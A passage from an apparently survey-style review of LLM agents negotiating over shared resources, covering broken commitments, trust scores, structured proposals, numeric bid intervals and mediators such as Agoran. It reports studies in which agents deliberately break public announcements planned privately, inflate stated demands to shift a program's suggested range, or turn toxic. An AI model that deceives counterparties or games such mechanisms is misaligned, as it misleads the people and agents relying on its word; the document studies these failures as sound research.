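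In another game, an agent proposed taking eight units of wood and leaving two for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini agreed and ordered two. The proposer then recalculated its order and ordered all ten units, because they would let it run its best project twice. The orders exceeded the supply by two, and again both agents got nothing.

Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia" and say that the agent's final reasoning didn't mention its own proposal. The agent did recall that GPT-5 mini had probably taken five to eight units of stone "as discussed". It seems to have remembered part of the conversation but left out the part about wood. It also called the larger order excellent "if supply allows it", so it may have been gambling.

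The researchers attribute the broken commitments to agents failing to connect the words of an agreement with the order they are about to place, but acknowledge that they haven't separated this failure from deliberate defection. Giving agents full information about the projects barely changed the rate of broken commitments, which shows that ignorance of the other side's needs wasn't the main cause but doesn't rule out forgetting or defection.

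Other experiments show that agents often do break their word on purpose. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models played six repeated games. Before acting, each agent wrote a private plan and then made a public announcement. In the conditions with the most deception, when an agent broke its announcement, its private plan already contained the deviation more than 90% of the time. The same model could be completely honest in one game and almost never keep its word in another.

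These agents only had to remember one announcement, so they had fewer chances to lose track than agents in a long negotiation. Shi and colleagues also found that some models treated announcements as binding while others didn't. An agent that keeps its promises can therefore lose to one that doesn't, even if both have read the same history.

*Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes promises that an agent never had the means to keep from feasible promises that it later breaks. Both agreements in the examples above were feasible, so checking them against the supply beforehand would have found nothing wrong. The problem arose only when the agents placed their orders.

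*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) classifies broken promises by their effect on the agent's own payoff and on the group's welfare. This could help separate defection from error. Defection is a plausible explanation when the agent gains at its partner's expense, but a mistake must have played some part when the breach predictably leaves both sides with nothing, as Qwen's did.

The problem also occurs outside bargaining. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents work together on software and found that they departed from their commitments even when they communicated well. The agents solved about three in ten of the tasks, compared with about nine in ten for human pairs under the same constraints.

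### Whether a record of others' conduct helps

Agents can keep a summary of how each party behaved instead of whole conversations. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a variant of Abdelnabi and colleagues' multi-party game. Five parties negotiate over five issues with four options each, and a deal needs four votes. One party secretly wants the talks to fail. The same parties play 20 games in a row, and every game has several deals that would satisfy the four honest parties.

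The program discards the transcript after each game, and each agent keeps only a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other party. In one version, the agent reports how often the others behaved well or badly, and a formula computes each score from these reports as (p + 1)/(p + n + 2), where p and n are the amounts of good and bad conduct. Older evidence counts for less. In another version, the agent chooses its own criteria and sets the scores itself.

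The agents soon identified the saboteur. Some games included two hard bargainers, honest parties instructed to hold out for more than their fallback. In these games, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. The table shows how often the parties reached a deal when agents set the scores themselves.

| What agents received | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Grok, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, one hard bargainer |
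|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Scores only | 47.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| Scores and advice on using them | 47.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 68.5% |
| Random scores and the same advice | 46.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% | 55.5% |

The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Scores alone did not produce a statistically significant increase in the agreement rate in any of the four groups. When the scores came with advice on how to use them, Grok reached more deals in both settings, and Gemini reached more when there was only one hard bargainer. Random scores did not produce a significant improvement, so the advice seems to have worked mainly because the scores were informative.

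Sarker and colleagues use the term "trust–agreement gap" for the agreements that agents lose because they don't make the best use of the trust scores they already have. To estimate the gap for Grok, they took the scores that agents had formed without advice and gave them to agents with advice. In games with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents had formed the scores.

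Many negotiations failed because an honest party voted with the saboteur. In games with two hard bargainers, this happened in around 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores and in up to 48% of Grok's. In these cases, one honest agent proposed a deal that would have satisfied all the honest parties, but the saboteur rejected it and so did a hard bargainer, which was holding out for more. Greed contributed, and so did a failure to think through the vote. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome.

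The extra deals also made the honest parties better off. With one hard bargainer, and counting failed talks as zero, their average gain over their fallbacks rose from 5.9 points without trust scores to 8.5 when Grok agents set their own scores and received advice. But not every model needs this kind of record. Without any trust scores, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached a deal in 94.5% of games with two hard bargainers, and almost none of those deals left a party below its fallback.

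### What a record should contain

The evidence most strongly supports including what each party needs and what the pool holds. When the program supplied project details, agents overdrew the pool less often and wasted less on equal splits. A smaller test suggests that agents can share these details themselves. In 20 games with strong conflict, Yao and colleagues told Qwen and Sonnet to describe their projects at the start of each round, and the share of overdrawn rounds fell from 28.7% to 17.5%. Telling the agents instead to reason about each other's goals lowered the optimum rate from 20.7% to 16.3%.

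It is less clear whether agents should also know exactly how much each outcome is worth to the others. In Erdogan and colleagues' trading game, some agents used this information to demand more. Yao and colleagues got their highest optimum rate, 64.6%, when agents also knew how the other's reward worked, but this test had only 12 games.

The record should probably also state the latest agreement separately from the conversation that led to it. In *Dialogue is the Plan*, Inan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents need explicit representations of shared commitments. In the Stanford game, the final prompt reminded agents of their budget and the number of resources they could buy, but not of what they had agreed. If agents lose track of the agreed quantities, repeating them in that prompt might prevent some broken agreements, but it wouldn't stop an agent that has decided to defect. Yao and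 colleagues recommend this kind of support but didn't test it.

Past results are useful if they include failures. Suppose a network agent wants to save energy by using less bandwidth, and its record shows that 30 and 40 MHz both met the delay limit. If the record leaves out a failed attempt at 20 MHz, the agent can't tell how far it can safely reduce bandwidth. Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management*, point out that a complete archive doesn't prevent this problem if the program retrieves mostly recent or successful cases.

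Chergui and colleagues therefore designed a memory that gives extra weight to failures and aims to retrieve a representative sample. In a simulated network, it came closer than five other memory designs to the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of the two agents' gains. The method can correct the balance only if the archive has kept the failures.

This matters more when agents use old results to choose their opening offers. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025), two agents that share bandwidth and processing power start from a baseline in their shared memory. If that baseline is poor, anchoring could make the next deal poor too. A record could reduce this risk by showing how much value each past deal left unused, but calculating this requires knowing both sides' utilities.

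## Structured proposals and numeric limits on bids

A record of past offers is only useful if agents can tell what each offer was. An agent that writes "something around 60 would work" may or may not be making an offer. Many systems therefore require structured proposals, which state the terms in a fixed format that a program can read. This catches impossible offers, but agents can still make bad ones. Some systems also calculate a range of suitable values and tell the agents to bid inside it. Bids then come much closer to a chosen compromise, although agents can shift the range by exaggerating what they need.

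### What a structured proposal contains

In Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein's data-rate negotiations, each agent explains its reasoning in one or two sentences and then proposes a rate from 0 to 100 Mbps. The other agents read both the explanation and the rate, and a separate program extracts the number.

A proposal for a deal over several issues needs an entry for each issue. In the five-party game of Sarker and colleagues, a proposal selects one option per issue, and the other parties vote on the whole package. An agent's reply contains its proposal or vote, a public explanation, and private reasoning that the program leaves out of the shared transcript.

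For tenants A and B, a structured proposal might give A six units of bandwidth and B six units of compute, with the public explanation that A streams video and B runs image recognition. In its private notes, A's agent could write that the deal is worth 18 to A and that A's fallback is worth 8. Keeping these notes separate should make the agent less likely to reveal them by accident.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for price negotiations, also has each agent record its beliefs about the other side, including how likely the other side is to be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Only the researchers see these estimates. Prices must lie within set bounds, buyers can't go below their own previous offer, and sellers can't go above theirs.

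*LLM-X* (2026) describes an exchange through which people's personal agents negotiate. Each offer includes its terms, how long it is valid, and the conditions for accepting it. A program checks that every counteroffer follows the required format and enforces rules such as deadlines.

### Which errors a program can catch

A program can catch some errors in an offer by checking it against the format, but to catch others it must compare the offer with facts that an agent may want to keep secret.

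| Error | What a program needs to catch it |
|---|---|
| A missing value or an option that doesn't exist | The format |
| A buyer that goes back on an earlier offer | The buyer's earlier offers |
| Shares that add up to more than the pool | The size of the pool |
| Acceptance of a deal worse than the agent's fallback | That agent's private values |
| A deal that could be better for both sides | Both agents' private values |
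| A false reason for an offer | Evidence about the claim |

If an agent proposes sharing eight units of compute when there are only six, a program can reject the proposal by checking it against the size of the pool. The 22–6 division passes that check because it fits the pool exactly. To determine that B should refuse it, the program would also need B's fallback and how much each resource is worth to B.

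In the games of Sarker and colleagues, agents often followed the format correctly but still accepted a loss. GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of games without step-by-step reasoning, but the researchers report a 67.8% rate of agreements in which a party accepted less than its fallback. With reasoning switched on, this rate fell to 14.7%, and for Grok 4.1 Fast it fell from 45.9% to zero. All these agents had space for private notes, so the space alone was not enough to prevent bad votes.

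A program with access to an agent's scores could block these votes, as Erdogan and colleagues' safeguard did in their bargaining games. This protects the agent from a loss but doesn't find it a better deal.

A correctly formatted entry can also have the wrong meaning. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* used two separate extractors to read the contract terms. They agreed on the payment in all but one of 276 deals that both confirmed. In the exception, GPT-4o-mini entered a price per unit in the field for the total payment. If a program treated a unit price of $45 as the total for 80 units, the seller would receive $45 for goods that cost $2,400 to make. A clearer field name or a minimum payment could prevent this.

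A program that fills in missing entries can turn an omission into a concession. In the car negotiations in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, agents can leave out terms they haven't discussed, and the program fills the gaps with the other side's previous offer. This keeps the talks moving, but if the seller has added expensive accessories and the buyer's reply mentions only the price, the buyer's new offer includes the accessories.

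### How the interval method works

Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein want to keep bids reasonable as well as readable. Before the agents start talking, a program uses the rates they initially ask for to calculate a range expected to contain the best compromise. It then adds this range to every agent's prompt.

Suppose tenant i asks for dᵢ. The program gives each tenant its own provisional rate xᵢ, which starts at dᵢ, and tries to bring these rates together. As before, the tenant's utility falls with the squared distance from its demand:

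Uᵢ = −αᵢ(xᵢ − dᵢ)²

The mediator has a utility function too:

U₀ = −γ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² − β(x̄ − t)²

Here x̄ is the average of the provisional rates and t is the mediator's preferred rate. The first term, weighted by γ, penalises disagreement among the tenants, and the second, weighted by β, penalises distance from t. The program looks for the rates that maximise the sum of the tenants' utilities and the mediator's utility.

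It does this by gradient descent, which means changing each rate a little at a time in the direction that improves the total:

new xᵢ = xᵢ − η[2αᵢ(xᵢ − dᵢ) + 2γ(xᵢ − x̄) + β(x̄ − t)]

The step size η is small. The three terms in the brackets pull the rate towards the tenant's demand, the average and the mediator's target. The program keeps each rate between 0 and 100 Mbps and stops when all the rates are close enough to the average, which becomes the suggested compromise.

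If two tenants ask for 10 and 90 Mbps, with all weights set to 1 and a target of 50, the rates stop moving at 30 and 70. At 30, the first tenant's demand contributes 2 × (30 − 10) = 40 to the brackets and the average contributes 2 × (30 − 50) = −40, so the two cancel. The target contributes nothing because the average is already 50. At 70, the second tenant's terms also cancel, with the signs reversed.

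The average is 50 Mbps, but the tenants are still 40 Mbps apart, so they haven't agreed. Agreement requires a larger consensus weight, γ. If α stays at 1, each tenant ends up 40/(1 + γ) Mbps from the average, so γ would have to be above 79 to bring both within 0.5 Mbps of it.

In the algorithm as printed, Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein set both α and γ to 7 and require all rates to be within 0.5 Mbps of the average. With these settings, demands of 10 and 90 would again settle at 30 and 70, so the algorithm would return no compromise. The experiments presumably used other settings.

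To get a range instead of a single number, the program repeats the calculation 100 times. Each time it starts from a slightly different, randomly altered copy of the demands. It then takes the mean of the 100 results and calculates a 95% confidence interval:

mean ± 1.96 × s/√100

where s is the standard deviation of the results. All this takes less than a millisecond. The prompt then instructs the agents to bid strictly inside the interval or explicitly justify the trade-off if they don't. The agents can argue as they like, and the game ends when their bids are close enough together.

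### What the interval does not guarantee

The interval measures how precisely the program has estimated the mean of its own randomly altered runs. It is not a range that contains the best deal with 95% certainty. If the random changes make the results vary with a standard deviation of 5 Mbps, the interval is about 2 Mbps wide with 100 runs and about 0.2 Mbps wide with 10,000, even though the extra runs add no information about the tenants.

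The supposed optimum also depends on the designer's choices. With demands of 10 and 90 and all weights at 1, the result is 50 if the mediator's target is 50, but 60 if the target is 80. Both results are Pareto-efficient, so efficiency doesn't favor either. The printed update also doesn't divide the target's pull by the number of tenants, so with more tenants the target matters more than the utility functions imply. With 20 tenants, it has ten times the weight it should.

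A more serious problem is that agents can move the interval by exaggerating. With all weights at 1 and a target of 50, the average of two tenants' rates settles at

(2 × average demand + 50)/3.

Suppose the tenants really want 10 and 60. If both are honest, the average outcome is (2 × 35 + 50)/3 = 40. If the second tenant's agent claims to need 90, the average demand rises to 50, and the average outcome also rises to 50. Changing the consensus weight γ wouldn't help, because it affects how far apart the tenants end up but not their average.

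The exaggeration brings the rate closer to what the second tenant wants, so its loss falls from 20² = 400 to 10² = 100. The first tenant's loss rises from 30² = 900 to 40² = 1,600, and their combined loss rises by 400. The limit therefore rewards the inflated demands it should restrain, because the program accepts the opening demands without checking them and restricts only later bids.

The first tenant can do the same. If one agent claims to need 0 and the other 100, the result is 50 whatever the tenants really need, and the interval reflects only the mediator's target.

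An agent can also break the rule. A log in *Symbiotic Agents* shows an interval of 62–70 Mbps for the mediator, which bid 65. The two tenants bid 50 and 75, and neither mentioned the interval in its reasoning. Their prompts may have contained a different range, but both bids are also outside the 55–65 suggested in the example prompt printed with the log. If an agent does justify an exception, its justification could be false. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein leave for future work a program that checks every numeric action before it takes effect.

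A separate interval for each resource could even prevent an efficient deal. Suppose A and B each ask for all the bandwidth and all the compute, and a program looks for a compromise on each resource. With equal weights, it would suggest an even split, worth 12 to each agent. If the weights reflected that A values bandwidth three times as much as B does, and the reverse for compute, it would suggest 4.5 units of its preferred resource for each agent, a deal worth 15 to each. The best deal for both gives A all the bandwidth and B all the compute. It is worth 18 to each, but it lies far outside a narrow interval around either compromise. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein suggest calculating the whole efficient frontier when there are several issues, and their later system, *Agoran*, gives agents a menu of offers instead of an interval.

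### Results with and without the interval

Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein varied the tenants' demands between 0 and 100 Mbps in their experiments. The table shows how far, on average, agents with and without the interval were from the rate the researchers treat as optimal.

| Model | Error without interval (Mbps) | Error with interval (Mbps) | Rounds without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 0.6 | 2.5 → 2.5 |
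| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 → 2.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 12.0 | 0.9 | 3.3 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 9.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 → 3.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0 | 1.2 | 4.5 → 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5 | 1.3 | 10.0 → 10.0 |

The interval reduced the error by a factor of 8 to 19. It helped small models nearly as much as large ones, but it didn't consistently shorten the talks. In groups of 2 to 20 agents, the median error stayed below 1.3 Mbps with the interval, while without it the error was between 10 and 22 Mbps and grew with the number of agents.

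These figures show that language models can follow a numeric instruction. They are much weaker evidence about efficiency, because the interval is itself an estimate of the rate used for scoring. An agent given the interval can get a low error by repeating a number from its prompt, while an agent without it has to guess the designer's weights and target, and may score badly even if it settles on a sensible compromise. The error also covers all rounds, so cautious or ambitious opening bids may raise the error for agents that later agree on a good rate.

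With well-chosen settings, the gradient-descent optimiser had an error of 0.9 Mbps without any language model, about the same as most of the agents it guided. Its error was 22 Mbps with poor settings, worse than that of any model on its own. The agents therefore add little to a well-tuned optimiser if the only goal is to find this compromise. Any advantage would have to come from translating a tenant's wishes into numbers or departing from the formula when that gives a better result, and the error doesn't measure how well they do either.

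Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein also had three people from their laboratory rate 50 negotiations on a scale from 0 to 5. With the interval, GPT-4o's fairness score rose from 4.2 to 5.0 and its alignment score from 3.2 to 4.9. "Alignment" included how well agents respected the optimiser's constraints, so part of that increase follows from how the score was defined. Qwen2.5-VL 32B's fairness score fell from 3.3 to 2.7, though with so few raters and samples this could be chance.

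In a demonstration with moving vehicles, the full system used about 44% fewer radio resources than a comparison system with a fixed rate of 55 Mbps. When the signal weakened, the tenants renegotiated from 51 to 13 Mbps and later agreed to switch off the base station, while the comparison system kept trying to deliver 55. Agents without an interval might have saved a similar amount by renegotiating, so the saving can't be attributed to the interval.

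### Advice compared with orders

*MAESTRO*, the earlier system, shows that the wording of the guidance matters a great deal. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each of three designs, with groups of two, five and ten agents and at most four rounds. One design had no optimiser. In the other two, an optimiser proposed a rate, which the prompt presented as a suggestion in one design and as a firm instruction in the other.

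Without an optimiser, the agents missed the calculated compromise by an average of 8 Mbps (standard deviation 3). The suggestion brought them closer, and the firm instruction made them match it.

This match is unsurprising, because the researchers measured the error against the output of the same optimiser. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues recommend against following the optimiser strictly, because it only approximates the true optimum and the language model may capture something about a tenant's wishes that the utility function leaves out.

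An agent that can ignore advice for a good reason can also ignore it out of greed. The experiments don't show how large this risk is, because the comparison of optimisers didn't vary the agents' personalities and the agents in *MAESTRO*'s personality experiment had no optimiser. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues demonstrated the full system with optimisers, and one agent turned toxic. The talks became more cooperative after the system sent that agent a warning, so the demonstration can't show whether the optimisers restrained it. The *Symbiotic Agents* experiments didn't make tenants deliberately greedy or dishonest. It is therefore unknown how well a calculated limit alone restrains an agent that tries to get around it.

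### A search program that makes offers workable

Instead of limiting what the model may propose, a program can repair the proposal afterwards. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G*, one agent manages broadband traffic and the other urgent traffic, with delay limits of 50 and 10 milliseconds. They share 100 MHz of bandwidth and 100 GHz of processor capacity, and have up to five rounds to reach a deal:

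1. A simulation predicts each agent's delays under many possible radio conditions.
2. If both agents meet their delay targets without holding far more than they need, and their shares fit the pool, the program accepts the deal.
3. Otherwise, a small language model suggests one new share for each agent in turn, based on what the other agent has left over.
4. A search program works out whether bandwidth or processing is the bottleneck and adjusts the suggested share step by step, within what is left, until the agent meets its target.

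A hallucinated number does little harm in this design if the search can correct it. But the search can't create capacity, so if the other agent holds too much, no adjustment to the remaining share will be enough. After five rounds, the program returns the last shares anyway.

How well the search program prevents missed delay limits also depends on the condition it has to satisfy. Two versions used the program with different conditions. In the first, the agents checked the average predicted delay. In the second, they checked the average delay in the very worst cases, increased it if the prediction was uncertain, and aimed for 80% of the permitted limit. Across 200 negotiations, urgent traffic missed its 10-millisecond limit 11 times in the first version and never in the second.

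The safer version held more resources in reserve. Its energy savings were mostly between 2% and 15%, compared with 26% to 30% for the version that relied on averages. Whether the extra reserve is wasteful depends on how much harm a missed deadline would do.

*LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* reports that 99.999% of urgent delays in the first version were below 7.4 milliseconds, which doesn't fit with 11 missed deadlines in 200 negotiations unless the two figures describe different delays. The experiment also barely tests conflict, because resources weren't scarce. Even with the weakest simulated signal, about 26 of the 100 MHz would carry both agents' basic traffic. And since every agent used the search program, the experiment can't show how many bad deals the program prevented.

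### An earlier workflow for working out what others want

The interval and the search program both do calculations for the model. In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead gave agents a procedure for reasoning about the other side and tested it on "Deal or No Deal", a game in which two agents divide books, hats and balls. Each agent privately assigns a value to every type of item, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each agent.

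An agent that follows the procedure starts with a list of all the values the other side might have. It looks for the division that gives it the most points and could still be envy-free, meaning neither side would rather have the other's share. If the other agent rejects the proposal, the first agent uses Bayes' rule to lower the probability of values that would have made the proposal attractive, then searches again.

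Hua and colleagues selected 50 difficult games in which the two sides wanted similar things. They reported results for the 44 that had an envy-free solution. The table shows the share of games with each outcome, without and with the procedure. The best possible average total was 12.48 points.

| Model | Agreement | Pareto-efficient deal | Envy-free deal | Average total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
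| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% → 100% | 70% → 80% | 70% → 98% | 11.11 → 12.11 |
| GPT-4o | 64% → 100% | 41% → 86% | 39% → 100% | 7.14 → 12.18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% → 100% | 36% → 91% | 27% → 93% | 5.70 → 12.31 |

The procedure had agents look for envy-free divisions, so the increase in efficient deals is the more informative result. The agents didn't need to identify the other side's exact values, because different values often lead to the same best division. Claude 3 Opus achieved the highest total even though the true values remained on its list in only 80% of cases, compared with 95% for the other two models.

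These models are old, and newer ones may need less help. But Li and colleagues found in 2026 that a model still often failed to identify what negotiators cared about most, a problem the procedure addresses.

The procedure works less well when only one agent uses it. In that case, the agent without it got more points with all three models, probably because the procedure makes an agent consider what the other side would find fair. When only the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent used it, that agent got 4.88 points and the other got 6.57.

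Hua and colleagues conclude that two Sonnet agents face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose whether to use the procedure, but this conclusion seems to depend on a copying error. Their payoff table lists 5.07 points for the second agent when it alone uses the procedure, but their results list 5.70, which matches the reported total. The second agent gets 5.57 when neither agent uses the procedure, so it does slightly better by using it. This difference is too small to rule out a prisoner's dilemma, but the reported averages don't support one.

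The procedure also assumes that a rejection honestly reflects what the other side wants. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that deception can defeat it. An agent that wants the hats could reject a good offer that includes them and ask for the balls. The other agent would then lower its estimate of how much the first agent values the hats, and could rule out the first agent's true values before finding the best deal.

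## Mediators that propose and steer

An agent that has to guess what the other side wants can guess wrong, and a dishonest opponent can encourage the mistake. A mediator can instead ask both sides what they want and then suggest terms. But the parties have much the same reasons to mislead a mediator as to mislead each other, and a mediator that believes their false claims will give bad advice.

### What a mediator can do

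Mediators differ in what they know and in how much of the deal they shape. In the bandwidth example, a mediator between tenants A and B could:

- pass on or summarise their messages
- hear each tenant in private and keep what it learns to itself
- write one draft agreement and revise it until neither tenant can suggest an improvement that the other accepts
- calculate several good divisions and let the tenants choose from this menu
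- recommend a single division, such as the one worth 18 to each

One mediator can do several of these things. Diplomats, for example, often carry proposals back and forth and meet each party alone, and *Shuttle diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) analyses this practice mathematically. A single draft lets a tenant object to a clause without defending a rival proposal or revealing its fallback.

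An arbitrator, by contrast, makes a decision that the parties have agreed beforehand to accept. If an arbitrator orders the 22–6 division, B has to accept 6, whereas B can refuse a mediator's recommendation of the same division and keep its fallback of 8.

### What confidential mediation adds to direct talk

*Multistage Games with Communication* (Myerson, 1986) describes what a mediator can achieve when all parties act in their own interest. In a "communication equilibrium", the parties report to a central mediator, and no party can expect to gain by misreporting or by acting against the mediator's advice. The mediator therefore needs a rule that gives the parties no reason to lie, so it can't simply pick the best deal for the reported facts.

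In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) calculated how much such a mediator adds when one party has private information and the other makes the decision. Suppose a tenant needs somewhere between 0 and 100 Mbps, with every rate equally likely, and only the tenant knows the figure. The operator wants to supply exactly what the tenant needs, but the tenant wants 25 Mbps more. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the rate supplied and the rate it wants.

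If the tenant sends the operator a single message, the operator learns nothing. Suppose the tenant is meant to say "low" if it needs less than 16.7 Mbps and "high" if it needs more. An operator that believed the message would answer "low" with 8.3 Mbps and "high" with 58.3, the average need in each group. A tenant that needs 10 Mbps wants 35, which is closer to 58.3 than to 8.3, so it says "high". The same happens with any other dividing line.

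A mediator can get the tenant to tell the truth. For these numbers, the optimal rule of Goltsman and colleagues works as follows:

1. The tenant reports its need to the mediator in private.
2. If the need is below 16.7 Mbps, the mediator recommends 25 Mbps.
3. If the need is higher, the mediator recommends 58.3 Mbps nine times out of ten and 25 Mbps otherwise.

An operator that hears "25" can't tell whether the tenant's need is low or the mediator picked 25 at random. The average need when it hears "25" is exactly 25 Mbps, so the operator does best to follow the advice. A tenant that needs less than 16.7 Mbps wants less than 41.7, which is closer to 25 than to 58.3, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

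The operator's typical (root-mean-square) error falls from 28.9 Mbps without information to 25 Mbps with the mediator. The best arbitrator would reduce it to 20.4 Mbps by committing to give the tenant whatever it asks for up to 75 Mbps. Several rounds of direct talk can also help, but no fixed number of rounds does as well as this mediator.

Keeping tenants honest requires some waste. A tenant that needs 60 Mbps gets 25 one time in ten, although both sides would prefer a higher rate. Without this randomness, the operator would take "25" as proof of a low need and supply only 8.3 Mbps, and tenants with low needs would start to exaggerate again. No mediator can eliminate this loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, where b is the gap between what the two sides want, the operator's average squared error is at least b(1 − b)/3.

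In this model, a mediator beats direct talk only when the gap is between 12.5 and 50 Mbps. Below that range, two rounds of direct talk do as well, and above it the tenant's reports are useless to anyone. A mediator that only relays or censors messages adds nothing, because the tenant could do the same by itself. But censoring can be valuable if both sides have secrets, since only the mediator has heard both.

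In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) modeled two countries that might fight over a resource, and found that a mediator who can't enforce a settlement can be as effective as an arbitrator who can. The mediator sometimes hides from a strong country that its opponent is weak, so the strong country accepts terms it would otherwise reject. However, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies to mediated bargaining too, so a mediator can't guarantee full efficiency.

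These results assume a mediator that keeps secrets, randomises in exactly the right proportions and has the parties' trust. A language model may not meet these conditions. In the house sales of Shah and colleagues, several seller models revealed their minimum price despite instructions not to.

### Mediators that know both sides' values

Erdogan and colleagues compared LLM agents' deals with and without a mediator, using four models and 30 markets from their trading game, where the highest possible total gain is known. In one version, two agents negotiated directly for up to eight messages. In the other, a third copy of the same model proposed a trade that would maximise the total gain, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it.

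With full information about both sides' values, the mediator came close to the maximum. But agents negotiating directly did better when they knew only which resource the other side preferred than when they knew its exact values.

When the mediator had less information, the agents did better by negotiating directly. Erdogan and colleagues explain that the agents could learn from each other as they talked, whereas the mediator had only the information it was given. But the preference rankings should have been enough in these markets. Both agents held the same number of units, between two and six, of the resource that the other preferred. Swapping all of these units would certainly benefit both agents and produce the highest total. If they missed this deal, either the mediator overlooked it or one of the agents turned it down.

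The comparison changes several things, including the number of proposals and the proposer's goal, so it can't isolate the effect of having a mediator. It also avoids the problem Myerson's theory addresses, because the researchers gave the mediator the true values. A mediator that had to ask the agents for their values might have received inflated ones.

Some systems go further and let a central program decide. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents? (2026)* compares free negotiation with procedures that match agents, such as workers with jobs or children with nursery schools, using the preferences they submit. Random serial dictatorship, in which participants choose in a random order, produced efficient matches more often than free negotiation in most settings. But with a GPT model and one set of preferences, free negotiation did at least as well as two more elaborate procedures, producing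 an efficient match 84% to 93% of the time.

Agents can also choose to hand their decisions to a mediator. In *CoopEval* (2026), language models design these mediators as programs that move for a player and cooperate if everyone else has delegated too. But in two of the games, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game, no design can produce cooperation and also guarantee that a player does at least as well by delegating as by playing alone, whatever the others do.

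### Agoran's menu of three offers

*Agoran*, the network marketplace of Chatzistefanidis and colleagues, combines a menu with a recommendation. In its main demonstration, three tenants share a base station. Media-Flex streams video in an airport lounge and wants a high data rate, Factory-Ops controls robots and wants short delays, and IoT-Sense runs city sensors and wants low costs. They negotiate in these steps:

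1. Each tenant describes its goal in plain language and sets limits, such as a minimum data rate or a maximum cost.
2. A program starts with 60 candidate ways to divide bandwidth, computing, transmission power and storage.
3. Over 80 generations, it combines candidates and alters them at random. It scales back those that exceed the supply and discards those that break a tenant's limits.
4. It keeps the candidates that are Pareto-efficient with respect to its own objectives, usually 20 to 40 of them.
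5. It offers the tenants three of these, chosen for being unlike their neighbours.
6. Each tenant's agent picks an offer and gives its reasons, and the mediator recommends one. The talks end when they all name the same offer.

The search method, NSGA-II, is a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. Its four objectives here are to maximise the total data rate and minimise total delay, cost and power.

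The agents agreed quickly. With GPT-4.1, they needed one round after stating their goals and took about two seconds. A one-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 100 GPT-4.1 negotiations also needed one round and took 1.3 seconds. The other Llama models averaged 1.3 to 2 rounds.

This speed is weak evidence of how well the agents negotiate, because they have only three offers to choose from, all within their limits, and can reach agreement by copying the mediator. Agoran's Trust Score, which rates the agents' conduct, even rewards them for doing so.

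### Why an efficient menu can miss the tenants' best deal

A menu of this kind protects agents from impossible deals. But its offers are efficient only relative to the objectives and data the program receives, and Agoran's objectives are system-wide totals.

In the example of tenants A and B, each has a utility of 18 if A takes all the bandwidth and B all the compute, but only 6 if they do the reverse. Both divisions use six units of each resource, so a program that measured only total use would rate them equally good.

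Agoran's limits rule out the worst cases because every offer must give each tenant its stated minimum. Above that minimum, the search does not account for what a tenant cares about most. The table shows the three offers from the first phase of the demonstration, with the figures that matter most to each tenant.

| | Offer 1 | Offer 2 | Offer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media-Flex, data rate | 60.72 Mbps | 60.02 Mbps | 60.06 Mbps |
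| Factory-Ops, delay | 1.49 ms | 1.48 ms | 1.48 ms |
| Factory-Ops, data rate | 34.82 Mbps | 35.40 Mbps | 35.52 Mbps |
| IoT-Sense, cost | €2.19 | €2.19 | €1.64 |
| Total data rate | 133.68 Mbps | 133.68 Mbps | 133.68 Mbps |
| Total delay | 12.60 ms | 12.60 ms | 12.60 ms |
| Total cost | €196.85 | €197.83 | €203.74 |
| Total power | 26.16 W | 22.84 W | 28.22 W |

Judging by the totals, offer 3 should not be on the menu, because offers 1 and 2 match its data rate and delay but cost less and use less power. Rounding may hide a small advantage of offer 3.

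By the tenants' own priorities, however, offer 3 is at least as good as offer 2 for everyone. Media-Flex and Factory-Ops get slightly higher data rates, and IoT-Sense pays a quarter less. The agents still unanimously chose offer 2, which uses the least power. The operator had told the mediator to prioritise saving energy, so the mediator was not neutral. The agents may have had their own reasons to agree, since offer 2 saves Media-Flex about €5 and the differences in data rate are too small for anyone to notice.

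The menu also depends on the tenants' honesty. Media-Flex had set a minimum of 60 Mbps, and all three offers give it barely more than that. If its agent had claimed to need 80 Mbps, every offer would have had to give it at least that much. The base station could have supplied this along with the other two tenants' minimums, which total 25 Mbps. The menu therefore rewards exaggeration before the talks begin, as the numeric limits in *Symbiotic Agents* do.

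### What Agoran's testbed results compare

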